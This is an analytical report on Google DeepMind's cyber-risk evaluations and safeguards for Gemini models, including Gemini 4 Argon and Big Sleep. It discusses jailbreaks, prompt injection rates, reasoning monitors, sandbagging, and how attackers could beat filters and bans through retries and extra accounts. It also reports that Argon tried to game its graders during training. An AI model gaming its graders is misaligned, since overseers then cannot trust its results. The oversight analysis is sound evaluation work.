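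If the cyber threshold rose too, and Google expresses it as a number of hard v1 challenges, it must now be above 6 and no higher than 11. Gemini 3 Pro reached the threshold either way, but "alert threshold reached" may then refer to different standards in the 2.5 and 3 Pro documents.

### The argument over the new definition

The change to the critical capability level is more contentious. On September 22, 2025, Google replaced the criterion of a tenfold cut in attack costs with one of additional expected harm at a severe scale.

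The case against Google is largely about timing. In the spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert, and Google said that revisions within months might produce a model that reached the cyber uplift threshold. In September, Google removed the only number from the threshold's definition, and in November it released a model that might have met that number.

The rough calculation that had Gemini 2.5 halving the cost of an attack would have Gemini 3 Pro, which solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, cutting it to one-twelfth. The old level required a cut to one-tenth. The calculation isn't very reliable. Without the two challenges solved through shortcuts, the cost falls only to a quarter, and solving a challenge once in 75 attempts does not really save the whole cost of that step. But the same reasoning had made the verdict on Gemini 2.5 look safe, and it offered no such reassurance about Gemini 3 Pro.

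Axios reported in July 2026 that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had accused Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping promises to pause development near specified danger thresholds. Axios did not report any criticism of the cyber level's wording. Google made both changes in its September revision, which removed the cost figure and the sentence about putting a model on hold.

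Google defends the new wording by saying that its updated methods "more directly assess additional expected harm" in the real world, whereas it previously concentrated on a model's abilities in isolation. This is a good reason for the change, since a reduction in cost need not lead to much harm. Google also kept Gemini 3 Pro's cyber safeguards after the revision, as well as those against biological and similar weapons, even though the model no longer triggered the alert for those weapons.

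The answer would be more convincing if Google had published an estimate of expected harm from cyberattacks. According to its report, the aim of the cyber tests was still to learn "the average amount of cost reduction" a model would offer attackers. Google's experts had estimated the cost of each stage in major past attacks and what proportion of it AI could foreseeably automate. Google could apply the old definition with those estimates, but for the new one it would also need estimates of the number of attackers and the damage they would do, and it gave none for cyber.

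The cyber level's reliance on the undefined word "severe" adds to the difficulty. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the GovAI team member's review, argues that for biological and similar weapons the framework never explains how "severe" harm differs in practice from "significant" harm.

The redefinition probably didn't decide the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro by itself. The v2 result would have supported the same verdict under the old wording, at least if the stages the model failed made up more than a tenth of an attack's cost. But Google had a cost model and could have compared its estimate for Gemini 3 Pro with the old tenfold threshold. Publishing that estimate would have largely answered the charge.

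### Safeguards without a safety case

As with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the verdict meant that Google did not need a safety case for its cyber safeguards. It could instead report that it was continuing them "as a precautionary measure" and expected them to reduce the risk substantially.

Google trained Gemini 3 Pro to refuse requests when the answer would concretely help with an attack, and added filters on what users send. The model may still analyze published exploits, discuss how to write secure code, and answer general questions about offensive techniques if the question names no specific target and the answer is easy to find online. These allowances keep the model useful to security workers, but an attacker could still ask many harmless-looking questions and combine the answers.

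Internal and external teams tried to get around the safeguards, but Google did not report how often they succeeded. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists vulnerability to jailbreaks, meaning prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, among the main risks. Google said Gemini 3 Pro resisted jailbreaks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro but that the problem remained unsolved. The claim of a substantial reduction in risk may be true, but outsiders have no figures to check it against.

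### Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google released its next large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. Google reported in the model card that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro and, like Gemini 3 Pro, had reached the alert threshold but not the level itself.

Google also tested the model in Deep Think mode. When Google accounted for the extra computing cost, the model did considerably worse in this mode than without it, so an attacker with a fixed budget would do better to make more attempts without Deep Think. Even with a lot of computing power, Deep Think mode showed no sign of higher cyber ability. In the previous generation, Deep Think had done better overall than the ordinary Pro models.

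The card contains no cyber scores, although cyber was the area in which Google's models were closest to a critical level. Google reported only that there had been an increase. It did publish figures for other areas, including an average of 1.27 times a human baseline on AI research tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. The cyber increase could be, for example, from 11 to 12 on v1, which would mean little, or from zero to five on v2, which would undermine the main published reason for the verdict on Gemini 3 Pro.

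This is a step back from November, and it came at a bad time. The Gemini models had been over the alert threshold for cyber since early 2025, so Google could no longer rely on the safety buffer below the critical level. Each new verdict depended on direct tests, whose results Google had stopped publishing.

### The Flash models of 2026

The other general-purpose models in the series before Gemini 4 were smaller, and most were named Flash. The dates in this table come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page.

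| Model and date of card | Basis for the cyber decision | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 11 of 12 hard v1 challenges, 0 of 13 on v2 | Alert threshold reached, level not reached |
| 3 Flash, December 17, 2025 | Results for 3 Pro | Unlikely to reach the level |
| 3.1 Pro, February 19, 2026 | Additional tests, no scores | Alert threshold reached, level not reached |
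| 3.5 Flash, May 19, 2026 | Additional tests, no scores | Below the level |
| 3.6 Flash, July 21, 2026 | Additional tests, no scores | Below the level |
| 3.7 Flash, August 13, 2026 | Assessment under the April 2026 framework | No tracked or critical level reached |
| 3.8 Flash, September 2, 2026 | Results for 3.7 Flash | No meaningful new capabilities |

Relying on an earlier model's results is reasonable when the new model is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* gives that reason for using the Gemini 3 Pro results.

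The argument was less straightforward for the later Flash models, which beat Gemini 3.1 Pro at some kinds of work. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) states that the model "excels at agents and coding" but has no meaningful new capabilities in the areas the framework covers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) makes the same claim, but its results table makes the claim harder to accept. On DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 49% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12%. The gap was much smaller on a test of command-line work, where they scored 78.0% and 73.8%.

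A model can improve at software engineering without improving equally at hacking. But v2 tests whether a model can stay on track through a long technical task, and DeepSWE suggests that Gemini 3.6 Flash had become much better at that. Google was right to run additional cyber tests on both models rather than rely only on the comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it would have been helpful to see the scores. Google also strengthened Gemini 3.6 Flash's cyber safeguards to make it more resistant to jailbreaks.

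Gemini 3.7 Flash was the first model in the table assessed under the April 2026 rules. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* card, Google reported that the model had reached no tracked or critical capability level. Google has not defined a tracked level for cyber, so that part of the result adds no reassurance about cyber risk.

The table does not include Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialized model for security work that Google introduced in July 2026. The model has no entry of its own in the list of model cards. Google DeepMind (2026) tested it without safety guardrails on critical, hard-to-find flaws in large programs such as the Chrome and Safari browsers, and it did significantly better than the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. Finding flaws is only one part of an attack, but the result suggests that specialization can bring out considerably more cyber ability than the general-purpose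 Flash models show in tests.

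## Gemini 4 and the critical capability level

In February 2026, Google wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro, then its strongest model, fell short of Cyber Uplift Level 1, according to the model card reproduced by ConductAtlas. On October 13, 2026, Google made a new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, publicly available and disclosed that it could not rule out that Argon had reached that level.

By then, some people outside Google had been using a less restricted version of the model for two weeks, and a stronger model followed within the month.

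| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got access |
|---|---|---|
| September 30 | Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted security defenders and Google's own teams, without cyber guardrails |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | The public, with safeguards |
| October 28 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Trusted defenders only |

The public learned about the cyber finding the day the model was released, compared with 34 days after release for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

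### Twelve simulated attacks

Argon reportedly solved all 12 simulated end-to-end attacks in Google's tests, compared with five for the previous Gemini generation. These figures are hard to reconcile with those from November 2025, when the v2 set had 13 challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved none. Google may have dropped a challenge, as it apparently did with the two easiest ones in v1, or it may have built a new set. The 12 attacks are unlikely to be the 12 hard challenges from v1, because those test single skills and Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of them.

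The five are as hard to explain as the 12. If a later model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro solved them, Gemini went from solving no whole attacks to solving five during the months when Google published no cyber scores. If Gemini 3 Pro solved them in a new round of tests, better elicitation probably made the difference, and the zero of November 2025 understated what the model could do. The new set might also be easier. Each explanation implies a different rate of progress, so the step from five to 12 is more informative than the step from zero to 12.

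That smaller step is still too large to attribute to chance. If both generations faced the same 12 attacks, their results differed on seven, and Argon did better on all seven. If the two models were equally able, that would happen less than 1% of the time (0.5^7).

Once a model gets a perfect score, the test can't measure how far the model's ability exceeds it. Suppose the 12 attacks were a random sample of all attacks of that kind. A model able to solve only 78% of all such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of solving all 12. The score is also hard to interpret because one success is enough to solve a challenge. With 75 attempts per challenge, which is what Gemini 3 Pro had on v1, a model that succeeds in just 4% of its attempts would have slightly better than even odds of solving all 12. So the result is compatible with both a highly reliable attacker and one that fails on nearly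 every attempt.

How much the difference matters depends partly on the price of another attempt. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) gives Argon's introductory price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Input that the system has recently processed and stored costs 95% less. If an attempt took 300 steps, and the model wrote 500,000 tokens in total and reread an average of 250,000 stored tokens at each step, it would cost $12.50, with $5 for the writing and $7.50 for the rereading. At that rate, 200 attempts would cost $2,500, or $5,000 once the introductory period ends and the rates double. That is far less than the cost of months of an expert's time, so a 4% success rate is almost as good as a high one for an attacker who can fail without being detected.

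Argon reportedly also tried to game its graders during training. This probably has little effect on the cyber result, since a hidden flag is harder to fake than a persuasive answer. But a model can sometimes reach a flag without carrying out the intended attack, as Gemini 3 Pro did on two challenges. Even if Argon had done the same on one or two of the 12, Google would have had no good reason to rule out the critical capability level.

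### Longer runs and better scores elsewhere

Other results make a large jump in cyber ability believable. Google raised the model's maximum response length from 64,000 tokens to 1 million, and says Argon can think and write for hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single run. Carrying out a whole attack is a long task, and the early Gemini models failed at hacking largely because they lost track of long tasks.

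Argon scored 77.9% on version 1.1 of DeepSWE, a test of long software engineering tasks. Google had previously reported DeepSWE scores of 49% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those scores may come from a different version of the test, but the improvement is still reasonably clear.

Zorz reports that Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, a test of fixing vulnerabilities, which ties it for first place. Fixing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding it, but a high score on repairs doesn't show that the model can carry out attacks. Wiz, a cloud security company that Google agreed to buy in 2025, ran a test that is closer to a real attack. It had the model probe live web systems without seeing their source code, as an outside attacker would have to. Argon, a general-purpose model, beat 3.8 Flash Cyber, one of Google's specialized security models, at mapping what could be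 attacked, finding vulnerabilities and producing evidence that they were real.

### Why Google could no longer rule it out

In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind modeled the threat as a high-impact attack that becomes cheaper with a model's help. Gemini 3 Pro did not complete any attack from start to finish, which suggested that some stages still needed a human expert, limiting how much the model could lower the cost.

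If Argon completes all the simulated attacks, that argument no longer works, because the tests include no stage for which an attacker would certainly need a human expert. Google could still have argued, correctly, that real networks are harder than simulated ones. But it would have needed evidence that the extra difficulty stops Argon, and a test that Argon passes completely can't provide it.

The conclusion is weaker than a finding that Argon enables severe attacks. Cyber Uplift Level 1 also depends on who would use the model and how defenders would respond, and simulated attacks provide no evidence about either. "Cannot rule out" seems the right verdict when a model passes every available test and nobody has a good estimate of the harm.

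Sandbagging is also less of a worry for Gemini 4 than it was for Gemini 3 Pro. It can make a dangerous model appear harmless, but a model that solves every task has not underperformed enough to appear that way.

### The case for releasing it anyway

Google's framework has no procedure for cases where it is unclear whether a model has reached a critical capability level, but Google was cautious with Argon and assessed the model's cyber safeguards as well as its cyber capabilities.

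A safety case for a model like Argon needs five premises:

1. The safeguards recognize the requests that would help a serious attacker.
2. They hold up when someone tries to get around them.
3. Google notices people who keep trying, and shuts them out.
4. The people who receive an unguarded version can be trusted with it.
5. Nobody steals the model's weights.

The fifth falls under the security standard, described earlier, that Google's framework recommends for this level. The others depend on how Google runs the model day to day.

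#### Recognizing dangerous requests

Google's safeguards begin with training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out Google's approach. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, Punto Informatico's Italian summary of the post, Google's internal evaluations found that Argon refuses dangerous requests such as writing exploit code.

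Google DeepMind's safety report measures coverage and adversarial robustness separately and gives cyber results for each. Coverage is how many of the dangerous uses the safeguards protect against, and robustness is how well the safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat them. Even safeguards that are impossible to defeat can be useless if they leave a dangerous use uncovered.

Coverage is difficult in cyber because attackers and defenders ask for much the same things. A defender may need a working exploit to find out whether a flaw is serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gets a million security questions a day and 1,000 come from people planning attacks. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones will block 950 malicious questions and almost 20,000 legitimate ones, or about 21 legitimate questions for each malicious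 one. Google could tighten the filter to stop more attackers, but that would make the model less useful for security work, and loosening it would let more attackers through.

Google can solve this problem by giving known defenders a separate version. If professionals can get what they need there, Google can refuse more requests in the public version.

#### Holding up against jailbreaks

Three further layers work while the model is in use. Punto Informatico describes the first as an analysis of the request and of the conversation around it, which should help against someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking questions. Next, internal components look for harmful inputs that appear innocent. Finally, a monitor follows the model's reasoning and breaks off a conversation that turns dangerous. Zorz adds that monitors watch the model's actions too and can stop them, and that Google had internal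 and external red teams test the safeguards. (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.)

How much several layers help depends on whether they fail independently. If each one misses a tenth of malicious attempts, and the misses are unrelated, only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. But the same disguise might work against every layer. An attacker who convincingly poses as a security engineer testing an employer's network has a story that fits the request, the conversation and the model's reasoning. If such a story gets one attempt in 100 through, the protection is ten times weaker than it would be if the misses were unrelated.

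Attackers can also retry, and the formula for repeated attempts works for them just as it does for a model in a test:

| Attempts | Chance of getting through at least once, if 0.1% of attempts succeed | The same, if 1% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 18% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Almost certain |

A low failure rate per attempt is therefore not enough, because the harm also depends on what an attacker gains from one success. A jailbreak that extracts a paragraph of textbook material does little harm, while one that reliably unlocks working exploits for any target makes the safeguard almost useless. Google DeepMind evaluates the severity of jailbreaks as well as robustness, which is sensible because a simple count would not distinguish between these two cases.

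#### Shutting out people who keep trying

The table also shows why Google needs to monitor accounts and close suspicious ones. If Google closes an account after 20 suspicious attempts, an attacker with a 0.1% success rate per attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, compared with 63% from 1,000 attempts. But an attacker who opens 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts. Closing accounts therefore works only if Google can link new accounts to people it has already banned, and well-funded groups are good at obtaining new identities.

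A whole attack also takes many exchanges with the model. Someone who gets one request past the filters still has to get the next 50 past them, and each gives the monitors another chance to detect the attack. This is probably the best argument for the safeguards. It applies less to a skilled attacker who needs help with just one hard step, and an expected-harm standard should give that kind of attacker the most weight.

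#### What the safeguards leave over

Google's own rules forbid it to release a model at a critical level unless it judges the remaining risk acceptable, so it must have made that judgment before releasing Argon. The judgment seems reasonable for beginners, who would need the model's help at every stage and would have to defeat the safeguards repeatedly. It is harder to assess for professionals, who need less from the model and know how to make a request look legitimate. They can also turn to other companies' models or to models they run themselves, which makes them harder to stop but also reduces what Argon adds.

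Two other protections deal with attacks that no user asked for. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, a piece of code or an email so that an AI agent will read and follow them. Punto Informatico reports that Argon followed such instructions in 0.7% of cases in tests. That rate is low, but an attacker who planted 100 independent traps would have about an even chance that at least one worked. Google also monitors the agent's actions and reasoning for signs that it is pursuing its goal in unintended ways. These measures do not address Cyber Uplift Level 1, which concerns help to human attackers, but a capable hacking model is also dangerous if someone else can hijack it.

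### The Fairwind Program

*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30 for coding, office work and cyber defense. The first outsiders to use it were members of the Fairwind Program, through which Google gives vetted security defenders access to its models. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes them as a select group. They and Google's internal teams got a version without cyber guardrails, which could help with requests that the public version refuses.

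Google said it needed a phased approach to release abilities at this level safely, and that it was still adjusting the guardrails in response to early testers. It was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for giving officials access to models before release. When Kavukcuoglu announced general availability on October 13, Google also widened access to Fairwind.

The idea is to give defenders a head start. If a new model can find flaws that older ones missed, somebody will eventually use a similar model to look for them, and it is better if the people who can repair the software look first. Argon had already found a critical flaw in hospital software by the time Google announced the model. But two weeks is a short lead, because a model may find a flaw in hours, while the software's maker needs time to write and test a repair, and hospitals and small firms may take months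 to install it. The public version's safeguards have to hold at least until those repairs are installed.

The program also makes preventing misuse depend more on vetting and less on safeguards. Again with invented numbers, suppose 100 million people use the public version, one in 100,000 of them would like to carry out a serious attack, and the safeguards stop 99% of those. Ten attackers get through. If Fairwind gives access to 5,000 people and one is dishonest or has a stolen password, that adds only one attacker, but that attacker can use the model's full ability without having to bypass a filter. Fairwind is defensible only if the vetting is strict, the accounts are well protected and Google monitors how members use the model, which it can still do after removing the refusals.

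Google had to base its internal approval of the unguarded version's remaining risk on who the users were, because it could not rely on refusals.

### Who marks the exam

Google defined the cyber level, chose and ran the tests, interpreted the results, and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a GovAI team member, objects that the framework lets Google involve outsiders "as needed" without specifying when, in what role or with what information. The review also notes that Anthropic has committed to seeking external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

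Google had already tested Gemini 2.5 Pro's cyber abilities on internal datasets, according to the AI Agent Index, a public database hosted at MIT. Keeping the challenges private guards against memorized answers, but it also means nobody else can run the same test under the same conditions.

The objection applies much more strongly to Google's decision about the safeguards than to its verdict on Argon's capabilities. A company that evaluates its own model has a motive to find it harmless, but Google announced a capability result that brings it extra work and unwelcome attention, so there is little reason to suspect that it skewed that verdict in its own favor. A reputation for powerful cyber models may help Google sell them to defenders, but the same scores would have done that without any statement about the critical level. By contrast, Google could sell the model to everyone only if it judged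 the safeguards adequate, and it made that judgment itself.

People outside Google were also involved, which partly answers the objection. Google's external red teams attacked the safeguards, the US government's process gave officials a chance to see the model early, and the safety report has a section on independent external testing for cyber. Outside testers can find problems that Google missed, but they do not decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and under the framework, no outsider can block a release.

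A proper outside review need not take much work. *Lessons from External Review* describes a review of an earlier Google DeepMind safety case that took six people about a day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. The team used an established method that breaks a case down into claims, arguments and evidence, and looks for any credible doubt that could change the conclusion. Google DeepMind only clarified what the main claim meant before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Four person-months is very little work for a company of Google's size, but three months is a long time to delay a model. A review could begin before the model is finished, since most of the safeguards carry over from one model to the next.

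### Tests that Google did not commission

The obvious remedy is for somebody else to test Gemini on their own challenges. Public benchmarks are no longer very useful for this. Axios quoted Slater, whose company sells continuous AI red teaming, as saying that its agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with some extra training and human expertise. By the end of 2025, the company considered these benchmarks "totally saturated". Slater wanted new benchmarks that involve longer attacks in realistic environments and measure how much effort or money an attack takes. Google's simulated attacks partly meet the first requirement, and its older cost model partly meets the second.

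The best independent tests now come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, shows how fast the leading models have improved. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an AISI range that simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

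Because no route was planted, the test avoids a common criticism of capture-the-flag tests, that the solver knows there is a flaw to find. Success on every completed run is also far stronger evidence than one success in many attempts, which is all that Google's counting rule requires. A result like this for Argon would show whether its perfect score reflects reliable skill or persistence.

AISI named only OpenAI models in this test, though it expects to test other developers' models. Models that score alike on software benchmarks can differ a good deal in hacking, so Argon would not necessarily do about as well as its rivals, and Google's results do not show how it would do on AISI's test. Most of the public evidence about Gemini's cyber ability still comes from Google or from testers it chose.

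The OpenAI results also bear on Google's safety case because the framework lets Google consider what other companies have already released. Google might argue that Argon adds little now that GPT-6 Astra is available. That argument should compare the public versions of the two models, with their safeguards on. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, so an ordinary OpenAI customer does not get the abilities that solved Zero Energy.

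### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon 15 days after Argon's general release. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called the model Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and long tasks. The Culled Criterion's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber Defense* (2026), an article from an AI-assisted news site, reports that Google pitched Carbon for the whole cycle of cyber defense, from finding a flaw, to proving that it is exploitable, to fixing it.

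Google reported that Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a security benchmark, and ran the published tests without guardrails. This is appropriate for judging danger, because Google's critical capability levels describe a model without added protections. The results may overstate what an ordinary customer would get, since a version with guardrails might refuse many of the tasks. A buyer comparing them with the results of a rival tested with its safeguards on could therefore overrate Carbon.

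Proving that a flaw is exploitable generally means building an exploit, and a model that does this well for defenders could do it equally well for attackers. Google therefore limited Carbon's initial release to trusted defenders, as it had done with Argon.

Google could hardly give Carbon a more reassuring verdict than Argon's. It had just said that it could not rule out that Argon had reached the critical level, and it presented Carbon as more capable, with cybersecurity as one of its main strengths. For a better verdict, Carbon would have to fail harder tests, or a new estimate would have to show that the expected harm was smaller than Google had feared.

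A wider release would also need a separate review of the safeguards. Filters that are good enough for Argon may not be good enough for Carbon, even if they stop the same share of attempts, because each attempt that gets through would give the attacker help from a more capable model.

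## Big Sleep and the discovery of real vulnerabilities

Gemini 4 Argon got its perfect score on simulated attacks, which may be easier than real ones in ways their designers never notice. Google has also been using its models to search real software for flaws since 2024, when Gemini still did badly on most capture-the-flag challenges. Outsiders can often check these results, because if a model reports a flaw in a widely used program, the people who maintain the program either fix it or explain why it isn't a flaw.

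### Project Naptime

Work on Big Sleep began at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in popular software. Glazunov and Brand (2024), two of its researchers, argued that models looked weak at finding flaws partly because testers gave them so few resources.

Their example was CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta in which a model receives the source code of a small program written for the test and must immediately answer with an input that breaks it. Meta had concluded that current models did poorly and were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defense. But the model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or learn from a failed guess. Human researchers do all three, and few would get far otherwise.

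Project Zero had been building an alternative, Naptime, since mid-2023. It let the model look up any function in a code browser and see where the rest of the program used it. The model could also write short Python programs to do exact arithmetic or build complicated inputs. A debugger, which runs a program and pauses it at a chosen point, let the model see what each input did. When the model reported success, separate software checked whether the program had crashed. The researchers ran many separate attempts because they found that models were very inefficient at exploring several ideas in a single attempt.

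| Test and model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Memory corruption, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

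The scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 1. In a buffer overflow, a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. The memory corruption tests cover a wider range of such errors. All four columns for these tests include a better crash detector that Project Zero added.

Project Zero reported an improvement of up to 20 times on the buffer overflow tests, from Meta's original score of 0.05 to 1.00. The lower score came from a single attempt without tools, and the higher one from at least ten attempts with them. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had 20 attempts in each setup, its score still rose from 0.02 to 0.99, so the new setup accounted for nearly all of the improvement on these tests. On the memory corruption tests, the new setup helped Gemini only when it had many attempts.

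The model averaged 0.26 per attempt on the memory corruption tests and scored 0.60 when given 20 attempts. It must have solved some tests often and others almost never, because if every test had been equally hard, success within 20 attempts would have been almost certain (1 − 0.74^20). Letting each attempt run for 32 steps instead of 16 raised the 20-attempt score to 0.76.

The original prompt for the buffer overflow tests did not mention that the model needed to exploit a vulnerability. When Project Zero added a sentence saying so, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

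Glazunov and Brand did not think these scores made the models useful yet. Every test program contained a flaw that the model could always reach by typing something in. The tests left out much of a researcher's work, which is deciding where in a large system to look and what an attacker could control there.

### How Big Sleep searches code

By late 2024, Naptime had become Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In its first large trial on real software, the team gave the model a starting point for its search, a method Google Project Zero (2024) calls variant analysis. Programmers who fix one flaw often leave a similar one nearby, and attackers have repeatedly exploited this.

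The team collected recent changes to SQLite, a small database engine that a huge number of programs use to store data, and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave Big Sleep the altered code and the programmer's description, and asked it to look for related problems in the current version.

The model reads the change and guesses what might still be wrong. It follows the relevant functions through the code browser, writes an input that should trigger the suspected flaw, and runs it in the debugger. If the program doesn't crash, the model uses the result to revise the input or the guess. If it does, the model works out the cause and writes a report.

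The crash makes the method reliable, because a model can convincingly describe a flaw that doesn't exist, but a description alone can't make a program crash. Still, a crash shows only that the program mishandles some input, and an attacker may have no way to supply that input or to gain anything from it. The method also misses flaws that never cause a crash, such as one that lets a shop's customers see each other's receipts.

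### The first SQLite flaw

Big Sleep's first publicly reported discovery in real software came from a run with Gemini 1.5 Pro. One of SQLite's functions kept a short list and used column numbers to choose a slot in it, on the assumption that the result would always be 0, 1 or 2. Elsewhere, SQLite used −1 to stand for a row's own identifier. The function did not allow for this, so a query involving that identifier produced a slot number below zero. The program then wrote data just before the start of the list and damaged a memory address it was about to use. Project Zero judged that an attacker could probably exploit this.

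The model found the flaw indirectly, as human researchers often do. It started from a large change only loosely related to the flaw and first investigated a different function. Its first test failed because the team's copy of SQLite lacked a required extension. The model then tried a built-in substitute, which crashed a function it had not been investigating. It produced a clear explanation of the problem only after the crash, in a summary that the team considered almost ready to send to the developers.

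People built the tools, filtered the changes, and chose SQLite as the target after a team in a US government competition used AI to find a less serious flaw in it. The SQLite developers confirmed the result by fixing the flaw in early October 2024, on the day they received the report. The faulty code had not yet appeared in an official release, so no ordinary user was at risk.

SQLite's developers test it heavily, including by fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes. One of the main fuzzing setups did not include the component with the flaw. Another used an older version of the function that did not have the flaw. A third would have covered the flawed code, but hardly anyone seemed to use that setup. Project Zero ran it for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw.

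That is a fairly weak test of fuzzing, since 150 hours is about six days on one processor core. The fuzzer was also poorly suited to database queries, because most random changes produce a query that SQLite rejects at once. The Big Sleep team itself thought a fuzzer designed for the target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities. At that point, Gemini could find a real flaw that existing tests had missed, but there was little reason to think it was better than the best conventional tools.

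### The attack Google said it had prevented

In July 2025, Google announced in *A summer of security* that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, previously known only to attackers. Google believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly stop a real-world attempt to exploit a flaw.

Big Sleep had a lead when it found the SQLite flaw. *Google's Big Sleep Foils Hackers by Spotting SQLite Flaw Before Exploit* (Abdullahi, 2025) reports that Google's threat analysts had already seen signs of trouble. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence division, writes that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code to find the vulnerability. Joyce does not name the Gemini version or describe what the analysts passed on. But looking for a flaw that someone has probably already found,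 in a program already under suspicion, is much easier than searching without a lead.

The official record, which Google supplied, divides the credit differently from Google's announcement. MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) names Vlad Stolyarov of Google's Threat Analysis Group as the finder, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The entry rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10, or "high", whereas the announcement called it "critical". The entry also describes an attack as complex. An attacker would first need a way to feed their own database commands to an application, according to an advisory from the SQLite maintainers quoted by The Hacker News (2025).

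SQLite's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 3.50.2 in late June, which confirms that it was real. But the public evidence of a planned attack comes only from Google, which did not identify the attackers. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that Google refused to give technical details, so it is unclear how the company knew that an attack was likely. SecurityWeek found no reports of anyone exploiting SQLite flaws in real attacks. It also found no SQLite flaws in the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, though that catalog is incomplete.

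Google may have had a good reason for this silence, since an explanation could teach attackers how it watches them. If Google did prevent the attack, there would also be no attack for outsiders to find. The case is decent evidence that Big Sleep can help analysts locate a flaw quickly, but the claim that an attack was prevented depends on trusting Google.

### Twenty reports

On August 4, 2025, Google's vice president of security, Heather Adkins, announced the first 20 vulnerabilities that the company had reported using Big Sleep. *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025) reproduces the announcement, which describes the system only as "powered by Gemini". Most of the flaws were in open-source software. Slashdot lists the media library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick among the affected programs, and also mentions a medium-impact flaw in the database Redis.

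Google said Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw without human help, and that a human expert checked each report before it went out. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* links this check to worries about false positives (reports of flaws that do not exist or do not matter). Google withheld the details until the maintainers had repaired the software, so at first nobody else could tell how serious the flaws were.

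The count of 20 also leaves out the candidates that experts rejected. If each check took an hour, experts would need 25 hours to find the 20 good reports among 25 candidates, and about a working year to find them among 2,000. Developers rarely publish the share of candidates that experts reject, although it largely determines how useful such a system is to anyone without a team like Project Zero. Big Sleep's requirement that a flaw cause a crash should remove most of the imaginary flaws, but not the real crashes that have no bearing on security.

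### CodeMender

In *Introducing CodeMender*, Popa and Flynn (2025) predicted that people alone would struggle to fix vulnerabilities as fast as AI finds them, and presented CodeMender, an agent that writes fixes. It runs on Gemini Deep Think models and has tools similar to Big Sleep's, including a debugger and a code browser. A second model checks its changes for mistakes.

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some with millions of lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it. CodeMender also rewrites code to make a whole class of memory errors harder to exploit, whether or not anyone has found a particular flaw.

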